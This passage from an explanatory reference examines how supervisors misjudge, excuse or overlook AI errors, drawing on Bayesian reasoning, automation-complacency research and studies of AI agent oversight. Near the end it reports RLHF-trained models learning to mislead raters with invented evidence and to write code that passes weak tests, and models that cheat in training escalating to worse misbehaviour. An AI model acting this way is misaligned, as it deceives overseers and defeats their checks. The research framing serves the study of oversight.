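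Schwartz gave his account when he was facing punishment, and the judge did not accept it as a complete excuse. The judge found that Schwartz knew of facts that made it highly probable that the case did not exist, and had consciously avoided confirming this. He fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000. The case is good evidence of how a supervisor can explain a failed check, but weaker evidence that Schwartz sincerely believed his explanations throughout.

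### A slip or a missing ability

People sometimes fail at things they know how to do. A tired speaker, for example, may muddle a sentence without having forgotten the grammar. Linguists since Noam Chomsky have called the knowledge "competence" and its use in a given instance "performance". The psychologist Chaz Firestone argued in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020) that the distinction should also apply to machines. A machine may fail because of how a test presents the task, so researchers need to compare it with people under similar constraints before concluding that it lacks an ability.

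Errors in counting letters are difficult to interpret. Language models have miscounted the letters in common words, but a model usually receives text in chunks of several letters rather than one letter at a time. If it counts correctly when the user puts a space between the letters, it can count, and the original error was a failure of performance, even though it looked like an inability to count.

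Even so, the error will return every time if the supervisor keeps using ordinary text, just as it would if the model couldn't count at all. Firestone's distinction is about what a system has learned and Weiner's is about whether the cause will last, so a failure of performance can be permanent. A supervisor who hears that a model "really" has the ability still needs to know how often it will show up in normal use.

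A supervisor can refute the claim that an error was a rare slip by repeating the test, which is much easier with a model than with a nurse. Suppose a developer claims that a model gets a certain kind of date wrong 2% of the time. The supervisor finds one error and asks five similar questions in new conversations. If the claim is true and the answers are independent, the probability of two or more further errors is about 0.4%. The questions should vary a little, because a model may give the same answer to the same words and a user may have stored the correction. One right answer on a second try proves little, since a model that fails half the time will often give one.

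### Real but trivial

A supervisor can also acknowledge that the system made an error but decide that it doesn't matter. This is often right. For example, a misspelled street name in a voter guide will rarely send anyone to the wrong polling place. The simplest check is to correct the error and see whether the conclusion, the total or the advice changes. If any of them does, the error was not trivial.

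In the *Mata* brief, a reader could have mistaken a wrong page number for a typo in a citation to a real case. Anyone who tried to look up the correct page would have discovered that the case did not exist.

Supervisors may also judge an error by the harm that happened to follow. Mitchell and Wood found that worse outcomes brought harsher responses. It is easier to miss that the same lapse looks minor when no harm follows. A wrong deadline is equally strong evidence about whether the system will get the next one right, whether an editor catches it or it reaches ten thousand voters.

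## When it is reasonable to discount an apparent error

Supervisors who think they have caught a system in an error may be wrong themselves. If the system has a better record than they do, it seems to follow that they probably are. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, discusses a strong version of this reasoning, the track-record argument. According to this argument, people who know an authority is more reliable than they are should replace their own judgment with the authority's, because any compromise between the two risks making them less accurate.

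Lange prefers a weaker rule, under which users should defer by default to a system that has proved itself. They should not defer when the question lies outside the domain where it has proved itself, when the system shows bias or keeps making errors, when a comparably reliable authority disagrees with it, or when the users have evidence that the system probably did not take into account.

### An answer key with mistakes in it

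A recent test of AI in physics supports the case for deference. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 50 unpublished research calculations collected from experts in theoretical physics. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50. At first the researchers thought it had got several of those 49 wrong, but when they looked more closely and consulted the experts, they found that Astra was right each time and the experts' own solutions contained subtle mistakes.

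The experts found and corrected their own mistakes, so the verdict doesn't rest on Astra's reputation. But a review that starts from disagreements misses any problem on which Astra and the expert made the same mistake, and some of the experts had used AI tools to solve their problems.

Astra was sometimes wrong when it disagreed with the experts. Without web access, it rejected two of the problems as impossible, though both had solutions. A physicist who had just watched it correct several answer keys might well have believed that those problems were faulty.

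### Who is wrong in a disagreement

Suppose a supervisor and a system answer the same yes-or-no questions, and their errors are independent, so that a mistake by one makes a mistake by the other neither more nor less likely. They disagree whenever exactly one of them is wrong. If the supervisor is right with probability $h$ and the system with probability $a$, then

$$P(\text{system wrong}\mid\text{disagreement})=\frac{h(1-a)}{h(1-a)+a(1-h)}$$

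For a supervisor who is right 90% of the time, 1,000 questions would on average produce these disagreements:

| System's accuracy | Only the system is right | Only the supervisor is right | System's share of the errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 98 | 18 | 16% |
| 60% | 60 | 360 | 86% |

With the 98% system, a supervisor who defers in every disagreement gets 980 answers right out of 1,000, compared with 900 for one who never defers. With the 60% system, always deferring gets only 600 right.

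A system with uneven capabilities might be right on 98% of physics calculations but only 60% of questions about election rules. Suppose a supervisor who is right 90% of the time answers the same 1,000 yes-or-no questions about election rules as the system, and the two make errors independently. If the supervisor assumes the system is 98% accurate on these questions too, they will believe it is wrong in 16% of their disagreements, when it is wrong in 86%. Deferring to the system in every disagreement would correct 60 of the supervisor's answers but replace 360 correct ones with errors.

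Supervisors may not know whether a question falls in the system's strong area or its weak one, and even modest doubt about this makes a large difference. Suppose a supervisor thinks there is an 80% chance that a question is in the strong area and a 20% chance that it is in the weak one. Disagreements between supervisor and system are far more common in the weak area, so when they disagree, the probability that the question belongs there rises from 20% to 48%. The system is then wrong 49% of the time, so siding with it is little better than chance.

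Astra's record in physics is limited in this way, because Chandra and colleagues tested only calculations with a checkable answer. In their experience, which they say they can't quantify, current agents don't share physicists' taste in problems and dwell on details that people might find uninteresting. A physicist who disagrees with Astra about an integral should therefore suspect their own working, but Astra's record gives them little reason to doubt their view of which problem is worth solving.

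The supervisor's accuracy also varies from question to question. In *Reflection and Disagreement*, Elga (2006) describes two friends splitting the bill after a modest dinner. One calculates a share of $28 and the other $280. Even if the friends are usually equally good at arithmetic, the first can be confident of being right, because an absurd-looking answer is more likely to be wrong than one that is merely different. Elga's rule is to ask how likely you would have thought you were to be right if, before working through the question, you had known everything you now know about the circumstances of the disagreement.

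An editor with a state's official election page open might be right about a deadline 99.5% of the time. By the formula above, the editor would then be right in 80% of disagreements, even with a system that is 98% accurate. But the 99.5% has to come from experience of how such judgments turned out. A strong feeling that the answer is absurd is not enough, since even expert Go commentators mistook AlphaGo's 37th move for an error.

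### When finding one cause clears another

Once it is clear that an error is real, the supervisor has to decide what caused it. In probability theory, "explaining away" has a narrower meaning than elsewhere in this reference. It means that learning one possible cause of an event was present makes another possible cause less likely. *When One Model Casts Doubt on Another* (Khemlani and Oppenheimer, 2010) gives the example of a homeowner who finds the lawn wet and concludes that the new sprinklers worked, but becomes less sure after reading that it rained overnight.

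The same reasoning applies to a wrong registration deadline. Suppose an editor thinks there is a 30% chance that the model is weak on election rules and a 20% chance that the web page it read was out of date. The two are unrelated. A weak model gets the date wrong half the time, an old page leads to a wrong date 80% of the time, and nothing else causes wrong dates. Bayes' rule gives these results:

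| What the editor knows | Probability that the model is weak |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 30% |
| The date is wrong | 61% |
| The date is wrong and the page was old | 33% |
| The date is wrong and the page was current | 100% |

The editor has to check whether the page was old before excusing the error on that basis. The 61% already accounts for the chance that it was, so an editor who lowers the figure further because "the page might have been old" is counting that chance twice. If the page turns out to be current, the model must be weak under these assumptions. If the page was old, the editor is back to roughly their original opinion of the model, with no reason to raise it.

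According to Khemlani and Oppenheimer, Michael Morris and Richard Larrick showed in 1995 that how much confirming one cause should lower the probability of another depends on how likely each cause was beforehand, how reliably it produces the effect, whether the causes tend to occur together, and how many possible causes there are. For example, if an old page always led to a wrong date, finding one would bring the probability of a weak model back down to 30%. If an old page seldom did, the probability would stay higher.

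Causes that tend to occur together are a particular risk with AI models. When a state has just changed its rules, many web pages will be out of date, and what the model learned in training may be too. Suppose the chance of a weak model is still 30% overall but 60% when the page is old. Finding the old page would then lower the probability of a weak model only from 76% to 63%. In extreme cases the effect reverses. *Explaining Away, Augmentation, and the Assumption of Independence* (Cruz, Hahn and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of two kinds of mosquito that carry the same fever, rarely bite, and almost always bite together. A patient who learns that one kind has bitten them should think it more likely that the other has too.

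Cruz and colleagues report that in experiments with neutral puzzles like this, people usually adjust in the right direction but by too little. *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* (2026) likewise describes people as often showing little or no explaining away, and reports more of it in most language models. So if supervisors are too quick to excuse a system they admire, the reason is probably not a general tendency to overuse this kind of reasoning. They may instead be treating a possible cause as a confirmed one.

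### Twenty answers and six excuses

Excuses that seem harmless one at a time can add up. A Beta distribution can represent a supervisor's estimate of a system's accuracy as a tally of right and wrong answers. Beta(19,1) is equivalent to having seen 19 right answers and one wrong one, which gives an estimate of 95%. Suppose the supervisor then checks 20 more answers and finds 12 right and 8 wrong.

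If the supervisor counts every result, the tally becomes 31 right and 9 wrong, and the estimated accuracy falls to 31/40, or 0.775. If the supervisor excuses six of the errors, the tally is 31 right and 3 wrong, and the estimate is 31/34, or 0.91. A supervisor who is 90% accurate should overrule the system at 0.775 but defer to it at 0.91, so excusing the six errors changes the decision.

More experience will not correct this habit. If a system is right 12 times in every batch of 20 and the supervisor keeps excusing six of the eight errors, the supervisor's estimate of its accuracy will settle at 12/14, or 86%, when the true figure is 60%. Biswas and colleagues found that people are slow to revise their beliefs about an AI's accuracy, and selective excuses would make them slower.

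The excuses could be correct, however. If a search tool was broken when the system made those six errors and an engineer has since repaired it, the errors are weak evidence about the next answer. But the supervisor should then set aside everything from the period when the tool was broken, including the successes. Suppose the tool was down for ten questions and the system still got four right. Without those ten, the tally is 27 right and 3 wrong, and the estimate is 0.90. An excuse with a 50% chance of being true should count for about half. If this applies to all six errors, the estimate is about 0.84.

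The supervisor's starting opinion needs the same scrutiny. If the 95% estimate came from mathematics and the 20 new answers are about election rules, the mathematics record should count for much less. A supervisor who started with no firm opinion, represented by a Beta(1,1) prior, would estimate 13/22, or 59%, after counting all 20 answers.

### When agreement is not a second opinion

A supervisor who is unsure whether an answer is wrong might ask a second AI model. Suppose the supervisor is 90% accurate and each model is 80% accurate. If one model disagrees with the supervisor on a yes-or-no question, it has a 31% chance of being right. If a second model independently gives the same answer as the first, the chance rises to 64% and the supervisor should accept their answer. But if the two models always make the same mistakes, the chance is still 31%. A supervisor who wrongly assumed that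 the models were independent would abandon an answer that was probably correct.

Economists use the term correlation neglect for the mistake of treating pieces of evidence as independent when they partly come from the same source. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, show how much independence can matter with a disease that affects one person in a thousand. A doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. One positive result means only a 6.5% chance of disease, but two independent ones raise it to 83.1%. If the doctor and the AI both misread the same X-ray in the same way, the true figure could be close to 6.5% even though they agree.

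Amin and colleagues prove that someone who neglects the correlation between their own information and an AI's can make worse decisions with an informative AI than with none, because they count the shared evidence twice. The result is theoretical and holds only when the AI largely repeats what the person already knows.

There is good evidence that AI models share errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions, but their majority vote was only 84.3% accurate, below the 90.5% of the best single model. On yes-or-no questions, a majority vote of 15 independent models would be about 95% accurate even if each model were right only 70% of the time.

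Using better models or models from different companies may not prevent shared mistakes. Both *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) and *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors across two kinds of AI judge from different vendors, and the correlation persisted with the vendors' more powerful models. Users can't detect shared mistakes from the answers because, as *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) points out, a unanimously wrong panel looks the same as a unanimously right one.

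When a supervisor and a more accurate system disagree on a yes-or-no question, the system is more likely to be right, even if the two share some errors. Shared errors therefore do not weaken the case for deferring to the system in a disagreement. They are dangerous when the two agree, because both may be wrong. If the supervisor is 90% accurate and the system 98%, and their errors are independent, both are wrong in about 0.2% of the cases where they agree. If the supervisor instead makes every mistake that the system makes, this rises to 2.2%.

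### A record that nobody has checked

The case for deference assumes that the supervisor knows how accurate the system is, which requires checking its answers against the correct ones. Elga gives the example of two friends who judge a long series of horse races but never learn who won. If one friend assumed "I'm probably right" in each disagreement, that friend would eventually become certain of being the better judge. Elga calls this absurd, because the disagreements alone are no evidence of who made the mistakes.

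A supervisor who always defers makes the same mistake in the system's favour. Suppose the 90% accurate supervisor works with the 60% accurate system on 1,000 questions, settles all 420 disagreements in the system's favour and never looks up an answer. By this scoring, the system was right 1,000 times and the supervisor only 580 times, so the supervisor will defer with even more confidence.

The number of disagreements can still be informative if the supervisor knows their own accuracy from checked work. A person who is 90% accurate and a system that is 98% accurate can disagree at most 120 times in 1,000, even if they never err on the same question. If they disagree 420 times, at least one of those figures must be wrong for this kind of question. But a low number of disagreements does not prove that the system is accurate, because both may make the same mistakes.

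A supervisor who never checks outcomes can keep believing any explanation for an error, whether it is a hidden insight, a bad prompt, a faulty tool, a rare slip or a trivial fault. Suppose that one in five of a system's strange answers is an insight and the rest are blunders. "It saw further than I can" would explain both equally well, so thinking of it should leave the probability of an insight at 20%. Now suppose an independent check confirms 90% of insights and 10% of blunders. If the answer passes, the probability rises to 69%, and if it fails, the probability drops to 3%. The check is informative because insights and blunders usually give different results.

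The review of Astra's answers was a check of this kind. It cleared Astra on several problems but confirmed the error on one, which asked for an equation that would produce a given curve. Chandra and colleagues could easily have excused this failure, since they concede that the problem's solution involves some play on the terms of the question, but they counted it.

### The cost of accepting no excuses

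A supervisor could avoid being misled by refusing to accept any excuses, but this also leads to mistakes. If Chandra and colleagues had kept their original answer key, they would have recorded correct physics as errors and underestimated Astra. In the example of the broken search tool, a supervisor who counted all eight errors would estimate the system's accuracy at 77.5% and overrule it. If its true accuracy with the tool repaired was 95%, the supervisor would end up with 90% of answers right instead of 95%.

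Real users also lose accuracy by giving an AI's answers too little weight. Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, analysed data on 643 people who answered multiple-choice questions with help from either GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama-3.1-8b. The help raised accuracy by 21 percentage points, but people gave the AI only about a quarter of the weight an ideal reasoner would have. People using GPT-4o were less accurate than GPT-4o would have been alone.

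Kong and colleagues estimated in a simulation that giving the AI the right amount of trust would raise accuracy by about 2.6 points with GPT-4o and by almost nothing with Llama. Both models are long out of date, but the contrast shows that the accuracy people lose by refusing to defer depends on how good the system is at the task. The study could not determine how far these users treated overlapping evidence as independent, because the AI's evidence overlapped too little with their own. In theory, people who double-count shared evidence can be more accurate if they trust the AI somewhat less than it deserves.

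## Complacency: errors that are never noticed

Supervisors can explain or excuse an error only if they notice it. Human-factors researchers distinguish two ways of missing a machine's errors. Automation complacency means monitoring a usually reliable machine less closely than its error rate calls for. Automation bias means letting the machine's advice replace one's own search for information. People then either follow wrong advice (an error of commission) or fail to act because the machine gave no warning (an error of omission).

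Suppose Claude drafts a voter guide, checks its dates against official web pages and flags any that look doubtful. It gives a registration deadline that is a week late and doesn't flag it. An editor who found the last forty dates correct might approve the page without reading it, which is complacency. Another editor reads the page and vaguely remembers an earlier deadline, but drops the matter because there is no flag, which is automation bias. A third sees the earlier deadline on the official web page and decides that the web page must be out of date, and is the only one of the three to explain the error away.

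The printed guide has the same wrong date in all three cases, so a reader can't tell from it which mistake the editor made. All three editors accepted a wrong output. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) call this overreliance in *Measuring and mitigating overreliance is necessary for building human-compatible AI*.

### A machine that behaves the same way for twenty minutes

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that complacency makes people miss failures. Forty people used a flight simulator for four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine checked for malfunctions, and they had to catch any it missed. The routine's reliability stayed constant, either high or low, for some participants and alternated between low and high every ten minutes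 for others.

After about 20 minutes, people monitoring an automated routine with constant reliability were substantially worse at detecting its failures than people monitoring one whose reliability changed. Some of the constant routines were unreliable throughout, so a machine doesn't have to be excellent for people to stop watching it.

When monitoring was their only task, people detected failures very efficiently, whether or not the routine's reliability varied. They missed failures when other work competed for their attention, as it does for an editor who has to rewrite the voter guide while checking its dates. The boredom of watching a machine therefore does not fully explain the missed failures.

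Later research suggests that people also monitor a machine less well when it is more reliable. Bailey and Scerbo found this with a simulated flight system in 2007. Similarly, people searching images miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one in a hundred did. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues that because inspectors miss rare errors disproportionately often, the cost of verifying an AI's output can rise as the AI becomes more accurate.

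However, the total number of misses can fall. At Wolfe's rates, a searcher would miss about 35 targets in 1,000 images when targets were common and only 3 when they were rare. Similarly, a supervisor may catch a smaller share of a better system's errors and still let fewer through.

Parasuraman and Manzey's *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) reviewed the research and concluded that complacency and automation bias overlap, because both depend on where people direct their attention. In their model, good experience with a machine leads people to pay it less attention. Since the machine rarely fails, this usually has no bad consequences, so the habit grows. They found both problems in experts as well as novices. Simple practice did not eliminate complacency, and neither training nor instructions prevented automation bias.

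### Nurses given a misleading prediction

Looking at the evidence doesn't always protect people from a wrong cue. Dane Morey, Michael Rayo and David Woods tested this with 450 nursing students and a dozen licensed nurses (*How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings*, AI Frontiers, 2025). Each participant reviewed ten historical intensive-care cases and rated their concern for each patient from 1 to 10. They had no AI help, a predicted probability that the patient would need emergency attention, a chart with AI annotations, or both the prediction and the annotations.

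The researchers measured how well participants' ratings separated emergencies from other cases. Compared with working alone, participants did 53% to 67% better when the predictions were most accurate and 96% to 120% worse when the predictions were most misleading. A drop of 100% means participants could no longer tell emergencies from other cases, and a larger drop means they worried more about the other cases than about the emergencies.

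The algorithm struggled with some cases that nurses handled easily on their own, but the nurses lost this advantage when they saw a misleading prediction. Adding annotations to the prediction didn't significantly change the results.

According to follow-up analyses, participants didn't reliably recognise when a prediction was wrong, even though they were still trying and hadn't consciously left the decision to the AI. This makes automation bias a better explanation than complacency, although a rating can't show whether a particular nurse noticed an alarming heart rate but assumed the algorithm was right. The 120% figure comes from the most misleading predictions, so it shows how much harm a bad prediction can do but not how often that happens. Most participants were students, and none could examine the patient.

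People do not always follow a machine so readily. Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn't Automatically Make AI Better* describes a study of hundreds of professional radiologists, in which an AI working alone outperformed about three-quarters of them. But radiologists who could use the AI did about as well on average as those who couldn't, partly because they gave its predictions too little weight.

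### Recruiters with a better assistant

A good AI may also lead people to put less effort into their own judgment. Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, tested this by hiring 181 professional recruiters to review 44 résumés. The recruiters judged applicants' mathematical ability, and Dell'Acqua could compare their judgments with real scores because the data came from an international test of adult skills (Collins, 2024, *Human-AI collaboration*). He gave some recruiters an AI's recommendations and randomly varied the AI's quality.

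Recruiters with the better AI made worse assessments than those with the weaker one. They spent less time on each résumé, followed the AI's recommendations more readily and didn't improve with practice, according to Big Think. Recruiters with the weaker AI stayed more alert and got better at working with it. More experienced recruiters accounted for the difference, which again suggests that expertise doesn't protect against complacency.

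A better AI can produce a worse result if the person checking it becomes less alert. Suppose a weak AI is wrong about 25% of applicants and an alert recruiter corrects 60% of its mistakes, which leaves 10% wrong. If a better AI is wrong about only 15% but the recruiter corrects just 20% of its mistakes, 12% are left wrong.

Collins asks whether it might be better for the human to be asleep at the wheel. The question is reasonable because recruiters can introduce mistakes as well as correct them. If the better AI would have been more accurate alone than with any recruiter, following it more closely would have improved the results. Dell'Acqua's comparison shows that people try less hard with a better AI, but to know whether they should have tried harder, we would also need to compare them with the AI alone.

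### Why careful inspection gets more expensive

Dell'Acqua's formal model attributes the recruiters' behaviour to the small reward for checking an AI that is nearly always right. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School study the same problem from the employer's side. As AI errors become rarer, an employer has to pay more to make careful inspection worth a worker's effort. Bastani and Cachon call this the human-AI contracting paradox, and Knowledge at Wharton summarises it in *When better AI makes oversight harder*.

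Suppose an employer pays a bonus $R$ for every correct output. The AI is wrong with probability $p$, and a check costs the worker effort worth $c$ and always finds the error. Checking increases the worker's expected pay by $pR$, so it is worth the effort only if

$$R \ge \frac{c}{p}$$

If a check costs the worker $1 of effort, the bonus has to rise as follows:

| AI's error rate | Bonus needed per correct output |
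|---|---|
| 10% | $10 |
| 1% | $100 |
| 0.1% | $1,000 |

The employer pays nearly all of this money for outputs that would have been correct anyway. Random spot checks don't solve the problem, because if the employer verifies one output in ten and pays the bonus only on those, the bonus has to be ten times larger.

Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* that more elaborate bonuses can't avoid this either. Under any scheme that depends only on measured accuracy, the pay needed to sustain a given level of effort grows without limit as $p$ approaches zero. For complicated schemes, their proof guarantees only slow growth, logarithmic in $1/p$. They also show that an employer can keep the cost finite by planting known errors.

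Both results assume that workers care only about money and effort and that an employer can't fine them. A $1,000 fine for each missed error would give a worker the same reason to check as a $1,000 bonus for each correct output, and a careful worker would never have to pay it. Few people would accept such a contract, but the fear of losing a professional licence may have a similar effect. Many supervisors also want to do their job well, although according to Knowledge at Wharton, professional norms alone are unlikely to sustain attention when an AI rarely fails.

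Even a supervisor who is eager to check has limited time. *Flow-by-Flow* gives the example of an agency that reviews applications. If AI triples the number of applications and better screening halves the error rate, the agency will approve 50% more harmful ones.

Bastani and Cachon's argument implies that an AI with an uneven capability profile is easier to supervise than a uniform one with equally rare errors, provided the supervisor knows where the weak spots are. If the AI is predictably strong at some tasks and predictably weak at others, inspection takes less effort because people can concentrate on the weak ones.

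### When checking less is the right choice

The human-factors researcher Neville Moray objected that missing a failure does not prove complacency. Attention is limited, so even someone who divides it as well as possible will sometimes be looking elsewhere when a machine fails. In his view, people are complacent only if they check less often than they should.

How often they should check depends on the cost. Suppose a check takes time $c$ and catches a share $d$ of errors, and an error that gets through costs time $L$ to put right. Checking an output is worthwhile if

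$$p > \frac{c}{dL}$$

Suppose checking a statement in the voter guide takes two minutes and catches 90% of errors, and correcting a published error takes an hour. An editor then saves time by not checking if the error rate is below 2/(0.9 × 60), or about 3.7%.

Now suppose the guide contains 1,000 statements. Claude is wrong about one in three of the 50 election dates and 0.5% of the other 950 statements. It makes about 21 errors in all, for an average error rate of 2.1%. An editor who knows only the average will conclude that checking isn't worthwhile, but this would be a costly mistake:

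| What the editor checks | Time spent on checks and corrections |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 21 hours |
| Everything | 35 hours |
| Only the election dates | 8 hours |

The objection therefore holds for the 950 other statements but not for the dates. It justifies less checking only if the editor uses the error rate for the task at hand. An editor who uses the average error rate is complacent about the dates, though the same reasoning would be sound if the system were equally reliable at everything.

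### How people supervise AI agents at work

Data on AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little help, show users moving away from approving each action. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports on a February 2026 study by Anthropic. New users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, let it run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with roughly 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But the experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of work steps compared with 5% for new users.

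Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, in which experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. It also notes in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), reposted by The Greek Courier, that Claude Code's default settings at the time required approval for every action. Some users may have just changed a setting they didn't like. The interruptions show that experienced users were still paying some attention, but users could only interrupt for problems they noticed. Without knowing how many errors the agent made, we can't tell what share they caught.

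Approval rates are just as hard to interpret. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of requests for permission to act, but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. Anthropic takes the high approval rate as a sign that many people click without reading. That may well be true, but if one request in a thousand is dangerous, a perfect safety reviewer would approve 99.9% of them, almost the same rate as someone who approves everything unread. A user may also reject a plan because they want something different, without finding an error.

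*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, which was not significantly different from the 67% of other developers who did so. Careful code review can't make up for approving actions without close review, because an agent's actions can do harm that never appears in the code, such as deleting data or exposing a password.

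Knowing about the risks did not seem to make developers more careful. Among those aware of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who weren't. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long developers had used agents. They needed to adjust for this because people who use agents more may both hear of more problems and approve more actions.

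The survey also suggests that developers may not adjust their supervision much to the task. Differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in how much autonomy they gave agents, while differences between activities, such as testing and planning, explained only 2.1%. The system-wide trust that Keller and Rice described would produce this pattern. But 70.3% of the variation remained unexplained, and some of it may come from different developers having good reasons to trust agents with different tasks. All these figures are self-reported, and the survey didn't measure how many errors developers missed.

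Outside coding, people may check less when an AI's output looks finished. Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) analysed 9,830 conversations with Claude from one week in January. In about 12% of them, Claude produced a document, a program, an interactive tool or similar output. Users gave more detailed instructions in these conversations, but were less likely to check facts (by 3.7 percentage points), question Claude's reasoning (3.1 points) or point out missing context (5.2 points).

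People may have checked less because the work looked polished, but Anthropic acknowledges other explanations. Accuracy may matter less for some of these products, and users may have run the program or shown the document to a colleague, which the chat would not record. The analysis also didn't measure whether Claude's work contained errors, so a user who asked no questions may have had nothing to find.

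To measure how often people detect errors, researchers need to know which outputs are wrong. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers using Claude Code in a test environment, Anthropic replaced one permission request partway through each session with a clearly dangerous command that could not run. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. Similarly, participants in Parasuraman and colleagues' study missed more failures after they had spent some time with a steady machine.

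Anthropic was using the results to argue for auto mode, in which software reviews most actions instead of the user. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also had less reason to be careful than developers working on their own projects. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the decline from 17% to 5% compares different people, and those with long sessions may have differed in other ways. The results also don't show why testers approved the commands. Some probably never read the command, but others may have recognised the danger and decided that it couldn't do any harm in a test.

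## What this means for supervising AI models

The research on people and simpler machines suggests how an AI model's successes could weaken supervision of its other work. The argument has four premises:

1. Supervisors get reliable feedback on an AI model's work in some domains, such as mathematics and code, but not in others.
2. Success in the domains with good feedback raises their expectations in the others.
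3. High expectations make errors easier to miss or excuse.
4. Judgments that nobody corrects then affect how developers train models, how evaluators score them and how much freedom organisations give them.

If all four hold, supervisors are most likely to miss errors on tasks where the answer is hard to look up, and the usual measurements will be slow to show these misses.

### How well the evidence supports each premise

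The premise about feedback has the most direct support. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) point out that benchmarks are often limited to tasks that are easy to grade. They gave models some of Epoch AI's own work, including graphic design and planning research projects, and held the models to the standards they expect of people. The leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. This work took more effort to grade than most benchmarks do, so supervisors will seldom have such a figure for their own tasks.

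Experiments with AI, such as the three-task study by Biswas and colleagues, also support the premise that expectations spread, but the measured effects are small. Expectations may also not spread to the domains that matter most here, since the people Vafa and colleagues studied did not generalise from mathematics to literature. However, nobody in these experiments had seen a model do anything as impressive as proving the Riemann hypothesis. Ibrahim and colleagues worry that general-purpose models create an "illusion of universal competence", which might come more from reputation than from any single success.

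Studies of both older machines and current AI provide evidence that high expectations make people miss errors. The evidence that high expectations also make people excuse errors comes mostly from studies of how people judge other people, such as nurses and subordinates, so this part of the argument depends most on analogy.

A recent experiment shows how easily people miss an AI agent's errors. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people each completed six Python programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct, had a defect that made automatic checks fail, or had a "silent" defect that the checks didn't catch. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functionality, but they resolved just 28 of 71 silent defects. In 34 of the 43 cases they missed, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

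Seeing the model succeed once may have been enough to make participants less careful. They caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The difference remained after adjusting for task difficulty, but the 11 cases came from just six people. Overall, participants caught about 40% of silent defects whether or not they had already seen a visible failure.

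Human judgments affect training, evaluation and deployment, but nobody knows how many of the mistakes in those judgments come from a model's reputation. If reputation has a small effect at each step, its effect could be very small by the end. Training may be an exception, because it can make a model better at producing the mistakes its raters tend to accept.

### Ratings that become training data

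In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's outputs, and developers train a second model to predict those ratings. The first model then learns to produce outputs that the second scores highly. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether this teaches a model to be right or only to look right. They gave 35 people three minutes to judge each of a model's answers to questions about long passages. Another ten people, all students with programming experience, had ten minutes to judge each of the programs it wrote.

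After RLHF, the models convinced people more often but were hardly more accurate. In one version of the question-answering experiment, people accepted 65.1% of wrong answers, up from 41.0%, and their overall error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, which is worse than guessing. The model had learned to defend wrong answers with selective or invented evidence.

Training might have this effect because becoming more persuasive can raise a model's approval rate as much as becoming more accurate, and persuasion may be easier to learn. Suppose a model is right half the time, and raters approve every right answer and 41% of the wrong ones. They will approve 70.5% of its answers. If the model becomes more persuasive and they approve 65.1% of its wrong answers, its approval rate rises to about 82.6%. Without becoming more persuasive, the model would have to raise its accuracy from 50% to about 70% to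 gain as much.

In the programming experiment, Wen and colleagues used an automatic reward that imitated human checking. They had found that people typically tested a program with two or three simple inputs, so they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests. The model learned to write programs that passed the evaluators' tests but were partly wrong and harder to read.

These experiments show that errors in human ratings can affect what a model learns, but they don't show a halo effect from reputation. The raters didn't know whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF, so they must have been responding to the answers themselves. The models were also small and are now very old, and the raters had little time.

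*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic found in August 2026 that models that learned to cheat during training went on to more serious misbehaviour. A rater who is too impressed to question a faked result might therefore encourage more serious misbehaviour as well as cheating.

Reputation is most likely to affect ratings when raters know which model they are using. A customer who blames their own prompt for Claude's error may not report it, and a developer who counts complaints would then record the interaction as a success.

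### Disputed evaluation results

When a model gets a test question wrong, the grader has to decide whether the model failed or the test was faulty. Tests are faulty often enough that either is plausible. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, Epoch AI reviewed eight benchmarks in October and marked one as verified and three as flawed. The other four didn't provide enough information for a verdict. In TheoPhysEval, the physics test, several of Astra's apparent errors were mistakes in the experts' solutions.

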